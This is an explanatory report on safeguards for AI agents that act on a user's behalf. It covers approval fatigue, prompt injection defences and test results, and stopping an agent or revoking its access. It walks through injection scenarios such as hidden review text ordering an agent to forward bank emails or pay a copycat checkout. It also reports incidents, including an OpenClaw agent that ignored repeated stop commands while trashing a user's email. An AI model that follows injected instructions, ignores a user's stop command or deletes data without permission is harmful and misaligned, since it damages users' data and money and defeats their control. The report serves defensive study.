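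Participants let through 94.1% of the required actions when asked to approve each action and 96.9% with automatic review, and completion was also high under standing rules. The better-performing designs therefore did not do better simply because participants refused everything. Even so, the best design let through four in ten overreaching actions. Participants reported feeling in control under all three designs, and their ratings did not differ reliably.

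### Why fewer requests did not mean better protection

The 35 people with standing rules wrote 140 of them, four each. They set 114 to "ask", 16 to "never" and 10 to "allow". An "ask" rule blocks nothing by itself and leaves the decision for later.

The clearest example is private information, where both actions were overreach, so "never" would have stopped them without blocking anything useful. Only ten of the 35 participants chose "never", while 23 chose "ask" and two chose "allow". Avoiding "never" was reasonable, since participants did not know what would come up that day and might have needed an exception.

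Of the 245 overreaching actions in the standing-rules group, "never" rules stopped 31 and "allow" rules let 15 through. Participants were asked about the other 199 and approved 133 of them (66.8%), compared with 40.3% and 46.1% of such requests under the other two designs. Participants had therefore approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead under standing rules.

The rules mostly removed requests about harmless actions. Each person answered about seven fewer requests than people in the approve-everything group, and five of those seven concerned the actions outside the categories, such as looking up the journey time to the airport. Overreach still generated almost six requests per person. The rules also may not have saved time. Setting them took about half a minute, and Yan's adjusted estimate of the total saving was 12.9 seconds, with an interval from 46.3 seconds saved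 to 20.6 seconds lost.

Automatic review provides a second test of whether fewer interruptions sharpen attention. Under it, people saw the seven overreaching actions alongside only three required ones, compared with 11 when they had to approve every action. They took longer over each request, roughly 12 seconds rather than eight, yet approved slightly more of the overreach. This suggests that inattention from too many requests was not the main reason people approved overreaching actions. However, 18 decisions may be too few to cause fatigue, so the result does not rule out a benefit over weeks of use.

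The approval rates for individual actions suggest other reasons. The percentages for standing rules cover only the 23 to 31 people whose "ask" rule produced the request.

| Overreaching action | Approve everything | Automatic review | Own standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
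| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

The comparison between columns is not quite fair, because people who strongly objected to something could choose "never" and receive no requests about it, so the remaining requests went to a more permissive group. But this cannot explain the difference in the share of overreach blocked, which already counts everything that "never" stopped. People who had set rules may have assumed that any request they received had already passed a check, but this is a guess, because Yan did not ask participants for their reasons.

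Some participants changed their minds. Before the day began, everyone answered eight questions about similar situations. In the standing-rules group, 56 requests for overreaching actions matched a question that the participant had answered "never", and participants approved 24 of those requests.

### Whether a harmless extra is a failure

Yan counts the call to the airport as overreach because nobody asked for it. Most travellers would probably be pleased that the assistant had checked the flight, and a person who sees the offer and accepts it has not lost control. The same argument could apply to the travel insurance, which some people would have bought if they had thought of it. The measure records whether users held the agent to their original request, not whether the agent harmed them.

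However, the result holds even when the call is left out of Yan's counts. The share of overreach blocked rises to about 68% for approving each action, 60% for automatic review and 45% for standing rules, so the order stays the same and the gaps remain wide. Reading private messages, or permanently deleting a document that the user had not mentioned, is also harder to excuse. A study of actual harm would need to ask people which approvals they later regretted. Yan's final questionnaire partly did this by asking whether each completed action was fine, unwanted or uncertain.

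The simulation provides limited evidence about regret. Participants did not risk their own money or messages. They might have guarded a real bank account more carefully, or become more careless after a month with a real assistant. One author wrote the script, decided which actions were overreach and analysed the results, although Yan registered the main analyses in advance and shared the materials.

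Yan first assigned people to the three designs at random, then recruited only for standing rules because that group had too few participants. Only 16 of the 94 usable participants from the random phase had standing rules. The gap between them and the approve-everything group was even larger (25.0 points, interval 9.8 to 40.2), so the later recruits evidently did not create the effect.

The experiment tested an unusually favourable version of automatic review, because its fixed decisions happened to send every overreaching action to the participant. A reviewer that let some through would have blocked fewer overall. The designs also differed in several ways at once, so the experiment cannot show that writing their own rules made people more permissive. Narrower categories might have led more people to choose "never".

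### Approval fatigue in real use

Security researchers studied this problem long before AI agents. Yan cites a 2008 paper by McDonald and Cranor on the cost of reading privacy policies, and 2012 work by Felt and colleagues on how Android users could overlook or misunderstand permissions. Michael and Roesner draw on similar research when they warn that people overwhelmed by requests often grant too much. This happens through habituation, in which a person who repeatedly sees the same kind of warning, with no bad result, stops reading it.

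Most measurements of how people approve agents' actions come from programmers. Anthropic earlier reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission requests, and it updated the figure to 97% in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A high rate does not prove that users are careless, because most of the commands are probably safe to approve.

In an experiment by Anthropic, a research vendor had 1,053 paid professional testers work on code in a test environment. Partway through, the vendor replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command, without telling the testers what it was measuring. Only 143 (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

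Anthropic used these results to justify changing its own product, and testers have less reason to worry about a practice environment than about their own work. Its article also does not report whether the company randomised when the dangerous command appeared. If it did not, some of the decline may be due to the kind of people who click through 50 requests quickly. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that confirmation fatigue is real and that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not produce safe behaviour, but points out that the automatic reviewer still missed 11% of the commands.

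Yan's participants did much better than the testers, stopping around 60% of overreach when they had to approve every action. They read plain descriptions and made only 18 decisions, whereas the testers read technical commands and often had many more decisions to make. The two studies differ in too many other ways to show which of these mattered.

Many users stop answering requests altogether. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with all permission requests turned off. Sixty-two percent of users have at some point used that mode or told Claude not to ask again about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer.

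Users seem more willing to let an agent run without approving each action as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an Anthropic study in which new users let Claude Code run without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this to mean that experienced users switch to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

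That method suits programmers who are watching the screen and can often restore an earlier version of a file. It would not have helped Robb, whose agent sent his address while he was out. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) also warns that, over time, supervising agents wears down the abilities needed to supervise them.

### Fewer requests, chosen by consequence

Builders have largely accepted that asking users to approve every action does not work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine and browser, and Anthropic describe approval fatigue as a core vulnerability. The usual response is to require approval only for actions with serious consequences.

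*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes a design in which an agent could move around a website freely while the software keeps a log and checks the result afterwards. Before a payment, a deletion or a change of permissions, the agent would usually need to show the user what it was about to do and get their consent. Muse works broadly like this. Meta's executives told Axios that people who must approve every small action may start doing so reflexively, so Muse asks about more sensitive actions and proceeds with lower-risk tasks that the user has already authorised.

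People seem to like agents that stop for confirmation only at selected steps. *When Should Users Check?* (Weitekamp and MacLellan, 2025) used a model of the time people spend finding and repairing errors to decide when an agent should stop. Of 48 participants, 81% preferred these intermediate stops to a single confirmation at the end, and tasks took 13.54% less time. Participants in *PrivWeb* (2025), a study of privacy in web agents, also wanted control over important steps and were happy to skip unnecessary ones. Neither result shows that users caught more dangerous actions.

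According to Anthropic's usage data, Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. People evidently read some requests, which is a hint that approvals might protect them. But a programmer may reject a plan because she prefers another way of writing the program, rather than because she noticed a danger.

Yan's experiment is evidence against this, because its standing rules were also based on consequences and gave the weakest protection. Anthropic's testers also missed about five in six dangerous commands early in their sessions, before much fatigue could have built up. Cutting the number of requests may keep people's attention from declining, but this evidence suggests it is low from the start. The requests also have to make it easier to compare each action with the task.

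Yan's requests stated the amount, recipient or data involved, but left out the fact that the task had never called for the action. A better request for the rail ticket would show the price next to the user's limit: "This ticket costs £95. You set a limit of £80." It could also state that the ticket is non-refundable and include an option to look for another train, so the user can do more than approve or refuse. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* mentions related ideas, including flags for irreversible actions, agents that disclose their uncertainty, and requests that let a person modify the proposed action. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests showing whether the user could recover from a mistake.

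Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues came closest to testing this with a display built around the task's requirements. The display saved time but barely improved accuracy, and it left people more confident in the errors they missed. A comparison of two prices may work better, because ordinary code can make it and the user can understand it at a glance, but most requests involve nothing so simple to compare.

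Yan proposes that an agent could also learn narrower rules from the user's decisions. After a user has approved several messages to her sister, the agent might offer to stop asking about those while still asking about messages to strangers. But *Let the Agent Do It?* observes that, among software practitioners, repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to keep moving. The agent could then turn the user's inattention into a lasting permission. Asking her to confirm the new rule helps only if she reads that request more carefully than the others.

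Yan also proposes that the agent announce an action, wait a few seconds so that the user can cancel it, and let her undo it afterwards. This suits reversible actions, because she doesn't have to make a decision each time and a mistake does little harm. It suits payments and messages to strangers poorly, because her silence doesn't reliably show that she consents.

A user who already knows that she wants no exceptions can choose "never" and avoid being asked. In Yan's simulation, this was the only setting that stopped overreach without relying on anyone's attention at the time. But "never" rules can be too broad, and participants' rules also blocked 11 actions that the task required. The setting works best for something the agent has no reason to access, such as a bank account during a search for train tickets.

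## Safeguards that work without asking the user

Yan's participants let through about four in ten overreaching actions even when they had to approve everything. Safeguards that need no answer from the user avoid this weakness, and they keep working while she is asleep. Builders use four kinds:

- Training makes the model itself less likely to follow instructions hidden in what it reads.
- Screening looks for such instructions in pages, emails and files.
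- Review checks each action the model proposes before it takes effect.
- Isolation limits which sites, data and accounts the agent can reach, whatever the model decides.

The AI industry groups its defences in much the same way. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) sorts them by whether they are in the model, in the guardrails and architecture around it, in the software that runs it, or in its tools.

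Suppose the user in Leeds has asked her agent to find a return ticket to London for £80 or less, and the agent opens a fare-comparison site. A customer review on the site contains two hidden instructions. One tells the agent to forward emails about her bank to a stranger, and the other tells it to buy the ticket from a copycat checkout. The forwarding has nothing to do with her task, but the purchase looks like what she asked for, and this difference matters at almost every layer of protection.

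### Training the model to resist

Anthropic and OpenAI both train their models against simulated attacks. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the method OpenAI uses for Atlas, an agentic browser it released in October 2025. The attacker is a language model. It writes a hidden instruction and sends it to a simulator, which runs the browser agent against the instruction and returns a record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker revises the instruction and repeats the cycle several times before it settles on a final version. It improves through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attacks. OpenAI then trains the agent to resist the attacks that worked.

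In one demonstration, a user asked an agent for an out-of-office reply, but the agent read a malicious email in the inbox and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. Some attacks took tens or even hundreds of steps, and OpenAI says its automated attacker found strategies that its human testers had missed. Anthropic, however, finds that human researchers consistently beat automated systems at discovering creative attacks. Each method probably misses attacks the other would find. OpenAI expects that prompt injection will probably never be fully solved.

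Atlas no longer exists as a separate product. BGR's *OpenAI Has Already Discontinued Its Controversial ChatGPT Atlas Browser* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced the browser's closure in July 2026, with a target date of 9 August. The Indian Express' *OpenAI to shut down ChatGPT Atlas browser* lists its replacements as ChatGPT's Chrome extension, desktop-app browser and cloud browser. Resistance that OpenAI has trained into a model can move with the model to a new product. However, any protection in Atlas's own code had to be rebuilt for each replacement, so tests of Atlas are weak evidence about the replacements.

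A well-trained model would probably ignore the fare-comparison site's instruction to forward emails, because forwarding emails has nothing to do with train fares. The checkout instruction is harder to recognise as malicious, since comparison sites legitimately send buyers to other companies to pay. If the model follows either instruction, a safeguard other than training has to stop the action.

### Screening what the agent reads

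Anthropic's classifiers scan for commands in hidden text, altered images and deceptive buttons or menus, and Claude's behavior changes when they detect one. Anthropic tested four models with and without these safeguards. It reports that attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 8.0% of the time against the model alone, 7.6% with the older safeguards and 1.4% with the improved ones. For Sonnet 4.5, the rate fell from 13.8% for the model alone to 1.9%.

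The older safeguards achieved very little, and a user told only that her browser agent "scans for prompt injection" could not have known this. The improved safeguards made more difference than the choice of model, since Sonnet with them resisted attacks better than Opus without them.

*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a similar classifier in Google Chrome. While the main model plans its next step, the classifier checks every page the agent sees and blocks actions based on content it judges to be a deliberate attempt to misdirect the model. Chrome's older scam detection runs alongside it. Parker acknowledges that the classifier cannot flag everything.

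Screening has a good chance of catching both instructions in the customer review, because both are commands aimed at an agent. It would probably miss a review that falsely claimed a particular shop sells the same ticket for £12 less. That claim contains no command and looks like any other review, but it could lead the agent to the same copycat checkout. A stricter classifier might catch it, but would also block many honest recommendations.

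### Reviewing what the agent proposes

Chrome's automatic reviewer is a separate Gemini model called the User Alignment Critic. The main model reads web pages and proposes an action, and the critic checks whether that action serves the user's goal. The critic receives metadata about the action, which for a purchase might include the site and the amount, but never the unfiltered page, so text on the page cannot influence it directly. If the critic vetoes the action, it sends the main model the reason, and the main model makes a new plan. After repeated failures, the main model can hand control back to the user.

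Google Cloud claims that if someone tries to hijack the agent with an injection, the critic vetoes the action instantly. This is plausible for the forwarded emails, which don't serve the goal of buying a train ticket. It is much less plausible for the copycat checkout, because buying a £70 return to London is the user's goal. Parker says the critic has less context but a simpler job. It cannot detect the misspelt company name or odd layout that might warn a person, because the isolation that protects it from the page also hides those clues.

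Chrome's agent therefore also tries to pause before it makes a purchase or payment or sends a message, so that the user can either give permission or complete the last step herself. For the copycat checkout, this may be the only remaining safeguard, and it depends on the user paying attention, which the automatic layers were meant to spare her from doing.

Muse's reviewer, Sentinel, checks whether the user or Meta has already allowed an action, whereas Chrome's critic checks whether the action fits the task. Sentinel runs separately from Muse on the same cloud machine. Meta says that nothing Muse does reaches the internet without Sentinel's approval, and that Sentinel asks the user for permission when needed.

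If the user in Leeds let Muse read her email but not send any, Sentinel should block the forwarding or ask her about it. If she gave it standing permission to send email, the forwarded messages might match that permission, much as sharing Robb's home address apparently did. A reviewer like Chrome's would have a better chance of stopping them. But it might not have protected Robb's address, because sending an address to a buyer who is coming to collect a keyboard serves the sale.

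Neither company has published a figure for how often its reviewer misses a harmful action. Mathrubhumi (2026) reports that prompt injections sometimes got past Muse's guardrails in pre-launch tests. In Anthropic's own experiment, its reviewer for Claude Code missed 11% of the dangerous commands, which gives some idea of how often such reviewers might fail, although that experiment concerned programming. A reviewer may also approve actions without the user knowing that the reviewer exists, as the Claude chatbot's unrequested email draft suggested.

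### Limiting what the agent can reach

Ordinary browsers already isolate websites from one another. Under the same-origin policy, code from one site cannot read or change another site's content unless that site allows it. An origin is, roughly, a web address without the part that identifies the individual page. If a user has her bank open in one tab and a malicious site in another, the policy stops the malicious site from reading or changing the bank's page.

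A browser agent can undo the browser's separation between sites because it reads and types on many sites as the user would. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested seven agentic browsers in late January and early February 2026. They showed that a malicious page could use Atlas's agent mode to take content from another site. They also found the preconditions for the same kind of theft in Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet, though the theft would first require a successful prompt injection. They conclude that the separation between sites in such browsers is only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection.

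Google restricts Chrome's agent with a set of limits called Agent Origin Sets. For each task, a gating function that never sees untrusted web content decides which sites are relevant. In the full design, the function keeps two lists, one of sites the agent may read and one of sites where it may also click and type. Chrome withholds everything else from the model, including ads that an unrelated company has placed on a relevant page. The first version Google released had only the list of sites where the agent could both read and act. Roesner and Kohlbrenner ran their tests less than two months after Parker described this version, so they did not test the full design.

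With the full design, the agent working for the user in Leeds would still read the hidden instructions, because the review is on the comparison site itself. If they had been in an advertisement from an unrelated site, the model would not have received them. Forwarding her emails through the browser would require access to her webmail, which the gating function should refuse because the task doesn't need it. The gating function might well accept the copycat checkout, because it looks relevant to buying a rail ticket. Chrome also restricts the web addresses that the model generates to known public ones, to prevent it from leaking private data inside an address, but this wouldn't exclude a fake shop that is already public.

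Muse gives each user a separate machine in Meta's cloud, which holds their data and login details and which no other user's agent can reach. This limits how far an attack can spread between users, but does little to limit what happens within one user's connected accounts. Muse can use passwords without seeing them, so a hijacked Muse could not reveal a user's webmail password, but it could still act in the account once it had logged in.

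At the launch, Meta also promised a Confidential VM for later in 2026, a version of the machine encrypted with a key only the user holds. This would keep Meta from reading the user's data and conversations, but Muse would be no less likely to follow a hostile instruction, since it would still have to read the page and the user's data to do its job.

A single product can be much stronger in some of the four kinds of safeguard than in others. Roesner and Kohlbrenner warned particularly against Claude for Chrome because an extension can insert its own code into web pages. They considered Brave, Edge and Firefox safer but more limited. Yet Anthropic's models are among the hardest to mislead in published tests. Claude for Chrome users therefore rely heavily on the model's resistance, and have less protection from damage if the model is misled.

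### Fixed rules and a model's judgement

Classifiers, the critic and the gating function all involve a model's judgement, so nobody can predict exactly which attacks they will stop. A fixed rule can give a stronger assurance, as in CaMeL, a research design from Google DeepMind that partly inspired Chrome's critic.

CaMeL separates the model that plans from the content that might mislead it. The planning model receives only the user's request and turns it into a short program. For the London ticket, the program might be:

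1. Get Friday's fares from the rail company's site.
2. Find the cheapest return.
3. If it costs £80 or less, buy it from that site.

A second model reads the web pages and extracts the details the program needs, such as the price and the departure time. It has no tools, so it cannot send, click or buy anything. Ordinary code then runs the program, tracks where each piece of information came from, and checks it against security rules before each action. One rule might forbid payments to a web address that came from an untrusted page.

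If the second model reads the instruction to forward emails, nothing happens, because the program has no step that sends email. This is true however persuasive the instruction is, as long as the code has no bugs. The payment rule would also block the copycat checkout if its address came from the review. But CaMeL doesn't ensure that the information on a page is true. The second model could still return a false price or a fare for a different station.

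The same separation makes the agent less flexible. The planning model has to write the program before seeing the pages, but the train may be sold out, a form may ask for a railcard, or a pop-up may cover the button. Some requests, such as "Do whatever my landlord's email asks", cannot be planned at all without reading untrusted content. The system could ask the user each time or let the planning model read the content and revise the program, but the second option brings back the danger that CaMeL removes. Someone also has to write the security rules, and writing precise rules was one of the main difficulties with permissions.

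Chrome takes a middle course. Its planning model reads web pages and can adapt to them, but the critic does not read them. Letting the planning model read pages suits a browser, where almost every click depends on what is on the screen, but it gives up the guarantee that hostile text cannot change the plan. Chrome adds fixed rules where practical. For example, it checks a list of sensitive sites, such as banks and medical services, and asks the user before the agent opens one.

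Meta has proposed another fixed rule for developers, the Agents Rule of Two. It allows an unsupervised agent at most two of three abilities in a session: reading untrusted content, using private data, and changing things or communicating with the outside world. A person or another reliable check must supervise an agent that needs all three. Muse often does, since it reads web pages, has access to its user's email and can send messages. Under Meta's own rule, Muse's safety therefore depends on how reliable Sentinel and the user's approvals are.

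Anyone who can read a fixed rule can work out in advance what it doesn't cover, but the gaps in a model's judgement show up only in tests or after an attack.

### What the attack tests found

A model's judgement comes with no guarantee, so its quality has to be measured. The newest independent figures come from the Frontier Hazard Tracker, run by the AI security company Gray Swan. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon did best, with compromise rates of 2.3% and 2.5% across 15 attacks, and that Claude models were close behind. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst, at 94.3%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives a rate of 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Connecting a self-hosted agent to an open model may therefore be far riskier than using the same software with a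 closed one.

Gray Swan says it pays for these public assessments itself and controls their conclusions. It developed 12 of the tracker's other tests with Nvidia, whose model came last for prompt injection.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published with the model on 24 July, includes results from an earlier Gray Swan benchmark. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the benchmark's results for several companies' models. The card also reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, as The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* notes. Two VentureBeat articles give results from Anthropic's system cards for two older models, with the safeguards on and off.

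| Model and setting | Attempts allowed | Safeguards | Success rate | Who measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon, Gray Swan tracker | 15 | Not specified | 2.3% | Gray Swan |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 1 / 15 | Not specified | 0.2% / 2.0% | Gray Swan's test, in Anthropic's card |
| Muse Spark, same benchmark | 15 | Not specified | 16.5% | Gray Swan's test, in Anthropic's card |
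| GPT-5.6 Sol, same benchmark | 15 | Not specified | 20.0% | Gray Swan's test, in Anthropic's card |
| Claude Opus 5, browser | Not specified (129 scenarios) | Not specified | 0% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.8, coding | 1 | Off / on | 7.03% / 2.09% | Anthropic, with a Gray Swan tool |
| Claude Opus 4.6, controlling a screen | 200 | Off / on | 78.6% / 57.1% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.5, browser | 100 per test environment, counted per attack | Off / on | 8.0% / 1.4% | Anthropic |

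The rows come from different tests, so they do not form a single ranking. Results can depend heavily on the setting. Even without any safeguards, Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but attacks usually succeeded when the same model controlled a computer through its screen. A coding result is therefore weak evidence for a consumer who books travel through a browser.

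Muse runs on a model named Muse Spark. In the July benchmark, attacks on Muse Spark succeeded within 15 attempts about eight times as often as attacks on Opus 5. Meta may have improved the model before Muse launched in September, and a test of the model does not show what Sentinel would have stopped.

Opus 5's result of zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios is impressive, but it is compatible with a true success rate of up to roughly 2%. If an attack would succeed in a proportion *p* of all scenarios, the chance of seeing no successes in 129 random scenarios is (1 − *p*)<sup>129</sup>, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 2.3%. Even this estimate assumes that the test scenarios are typical of what attackers will try, although attackers choose whatever works.

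These models are also being replaced quickly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, from September, says that the model did at least as well as Opus 5 on every prompt injection test it reports. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced still newer models on 9 November.

### What a 1% rate means over time

A success rate of 1% per attack sounds small, but an agent may face many attacks. If each attack has the same chance *p* of success and the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attacks succeeds is

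1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

With *p* at 1%, this gives about 10% after ten attacks, 50% after 69 and 63% after 100.

Independence means that the result of one attack doesn't help predict the result of the next, but in practice it usually does. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports Gray Swan's results for Opus 4.5, which can be used to check the formula against a real test of strong attacks.

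| Attempts | Measured success rate | Prediction if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| 100 | 63% | 99.2% |

The formula works fairly well for ten attempts but badly for 100, probably because some attacks or situations are much harder for the model than others. Suppose one hostile page in 100 always fools the agent and the other 99 never do. The average success rate is 1%, but visiting the same page 100 times is no more likely to fool the agent than visiting it once.

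Dependence between attacks can also increase the risk. An attacker who learns from each failure may have a better chance on the twentieth attempt than on the first, so the rate for a single attempt understates the danger. Even if every attack has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attacks succeeds could be anywhere from 1%, if they all succeed or fail together, to 100%, if exactly one of them always succeeds. A user cannot work out where she falls in that range from the average rate alone.

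A user's risk also depends on how many attacks the agent encounters. Suppose an agent reads 50 pages a day and one page in 10,000 is hostile. It would encounter about 1.8 attacks a year, and if 1% of attacks succeed, its user's yearly risk would be roughly 1.8%. These numbers are invented, because no one has good public data on how many pages are hostile. But they show why most users might never notice an attack, even though a million such users would suffer about 18,000 successful attacks a year. These attacks would probably cluster, since a page that works against one model can affect everyone using that model until the builder fixes the problem.

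Combining two safeguards may also protect users less than their separate error rates suggest. If the model follows 2% of hidden instructions and a reviewer misses 10% of harmful actions, the combined rate is 0.2% only if their mistakes are unrelated. The copycat checkout could easily get past both because it resembles what the user asked for. Chrome's critic reduces this problem by not reading the page, but the critic and the model whose plan it reviews are both Gemini models, so they may still make the same mistakes.

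### What the user can see and change

Users can watch the agent more easily than they can watch the safeguards. Chrome lists each step in a work log as the agent takes it, and users can stop the task or take over at any time. Axios reports that Muse shows users its browser. Muse's audit trail includes the actions it plans to take as well as those it has completed. But a list of actions doesn't show users how close an attack came to succeeding, or how many harmless actions the reviewer blocked.

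Isolation is the safeguard users can influence most. OpenAI advised Atlas users to keep the agent logged out of websites whenever the task didn't need an account, and this advice works for any browser agent. An agent searching for fares without access to the user's email cannot forward that email, whatever instructions a page contains. OpenAI also recommended narrow requests over broad ones such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed". A narrow request makes it harder for hidden instructions to pass as part of the task, and would also make it easier for a reviewer to recognise an action that doesn't belong.

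The builder decides almost everything else, including what the classifiers flag, which sites count as sensitive and how the reviewer interprets the user's goal. This is mostly an advantage in defending against attacks, because Google and OpenAI see far more attacks than any customer could, and Chrome's automatic updates can deliver a fix to everyone quickly. Few people would do better by adjusting a classifier themselves.

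Safeguards that don't ask the user are less satisfactory when users reasonably want different things. Parker says that Google will adjust its limits to reduce unnecessary friction while improving security, but doesn't describe a setting for people who would accept more friction. Someone who runs a charity's bank account may want a much stricter reviewer than someone shopping for T-shirts. Builders could let users make the safeguards stricter, for example by adding sites to the sensitive list, without letting them weaken the protection against attacks.

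A builder that sets the policy alone also decides what counts as a failure. Roesner and Kohlbrenner reported their findings to every company whose browser they had tested, at least 60 days before publication. Brave, Google and Microsoft sent thoughtful replies. OpenAI declined the report because it lacked a complete prompt injection attack, and Anthropic had not replied by publication. The researchers were asking what would protect the user once the model's resistance had failed, though OpenAI's position makes sense if that resistance is the main defence. Google pays outsiders up to $20,000 for showing a breach of the agent's security boundaries in Chrome.

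## Stopping an agent, withdrawing access and reversing its actions

When an unwanted action gets past every safeguard, the user may need to do four different things:

- interrupt the task, so that the agent takes no further steps
- revoke the agent's access, so that it can't return to the account later
- delete the data that the agent or its builder has already copied
- undo the effect in the world, such as a booking or a sent message

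Stopping an agent, withdrawing its access and reversing its actions are separate tasks. Suppose an agent sorting a user's inbox starts sending replies she never wanted. If she stops it after the tenth reply, it can still open her mailbox. If she disconnects the mailbox, the builder may still have copies of the emails the agent read. Even if the builder deletes those copies, the recipients still have the ten replies.

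### Summer Yue's inbox

Interruption failed in the best-known case, which involved Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence lab. Reports differ, so this account starts with her own posts of 23 February 2026, which Willison reproduces. Her OpenClaw agent had worked well on a small practice inbox. She then told it to check her real inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she said so. The real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software condenses the earlier part of a long conversation to fit the amount of text a model can handle at once. Yue says the agent lost her instruction in the process.

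Her screenshot shows her asking the agent at 6:00 pm what it was doing, then writing "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW" over the next three minutes while it went on issuing commands. One command was meant to trash everything older than 15 February that was not on a list of messages to keep. She could not stop the agent from her phone and had to run to the Mac mini that hosted it.

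How many emails she lost is unclear. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports hundreds, Dataconomy more than 200 and Gizmodo the entire inbox, while AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* records only an attempt to delete. The posts that Willison reproduces give no number. The command on her screen spared recent messages and the keep list, which is evidence against Gizmodo's account. It moved messages to the trash, where Gmail normally keeps them for 30 days, so she may have been able to restore them. The posts don't show whether she did.

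### An instruction and a switch

An agent works in a loop. The model chooses an action, ordinary software carries it out, and the model reads the result before choosing again. A message typed into the chat can influence only the model's next choice, and the model may misjudge or ignore it. If the current action is a script that deletes messages until no old ones remain, the model may not read anything new until the script finishes.

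A switch outside the model can end the run or shut down the process without waiting for the model. OpenClaw apparently had such a switch in February. PC Gamer quotes a reply telling Yue that the single word "stop" would have aborted the task. She had used the word only as part of longer messages, which the software seems to have passed to the model as conversation.

In version 2026.2.24, numbered for the day after Yue's post, OpenClaw (2026) added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" as stop phrases and began to accept exclamation marks after stop phrases. The current list in OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* also includes "stop don't do anything", so all three of Yue's commands should now work.

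The stop phrase still has to be the whole message. "Stop, that's the wrong inbox" is not on the list, so by default it only steers the agent the next time the model reads its input. Users can choose a stricter setting in which any new message aborts the current run. Even then, programs the agent started in the background may need a separate command. The documented method is to ask the agent to run it, so this part of the emergency stop again relies on the agent's cooperation. A button that needs no particular wording and also stops the background programs would serve a frightened user better.

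Users can sometimes revoke an agent's access instead of interrupting it. If OpenClaw was using a revocable key to reach Gmail, Yue might have been able to use her phone to revoke the key through her Google account. The agent would have kept running, but Gmail would have rejected its requests.

A user cannot stop a cloud agent by turning off her own computer. Anthropic's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud* explains that closing the desktop app cuts a Cowork session off from her computer, but the session keeps running. It could still act through her connected email. Scheduled tasks start even when her computer is off, so to stop them she has to pause or delete each one on the app's "Scheduled" page.

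### Withdrawing access from Claude Cowork

In May and June 2026, Michael and Roesner found that users could not revoke Cowork's access to a folder. New sessions started without the old permissions, but earlier sessions stayed in the app's history and still had their access when reopened. As far as the researchers could tell, users could end that access permanently only by blocking Cowork through the operating system, where that was possible, or by uninstalling the app. A user who had let Cowork tidy a folder of tax papers could therefore believe that its access had ended with the task, when reopening the conversation would restore it.

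Anthropic has since rebuilt much of this. New tasks on individual plans have run on its servers since 6 October. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely*, a cloud session can reach only the folders the user has connected on her computer, and only while the desktop app is open. The software checks each local file against her permissions before the session uses it.

These changes make it easier to cut off every folder at once, since closing the app does that, but they do not clearly solve the original problem. Tasks that began on a user's own computer before 6 October keep running there, and Anthropic's guides explain how access to a connected folder works but do not give steps for disconnecting one. Until they do, the safest course is to give Claude a dedicated working folder, as Anthropic suggests. The user can then end Claude's access to a document by moving it out of the folder.

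Disconnecting an account may also fail to cut off an agent's access, because the agent may have several routes to the same information. OpenAI warns that disconnecting one account from ChatGPT can leave other connected accounts active. Disconnecting a mailbox also may not end a webmail session in the agent's remote browser, and the user has to clear that session separately.

### Data the agent has already read

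Revoking access does not undo earlier data sharing. Plaid, which links bank accounts to other firms' apps, tells users in *How do I disconnect my financial accounts from an app* that disconnecting an app stops only future sharing. The app may keep the data it has already collected, and the user has to ask its maker to delete it.

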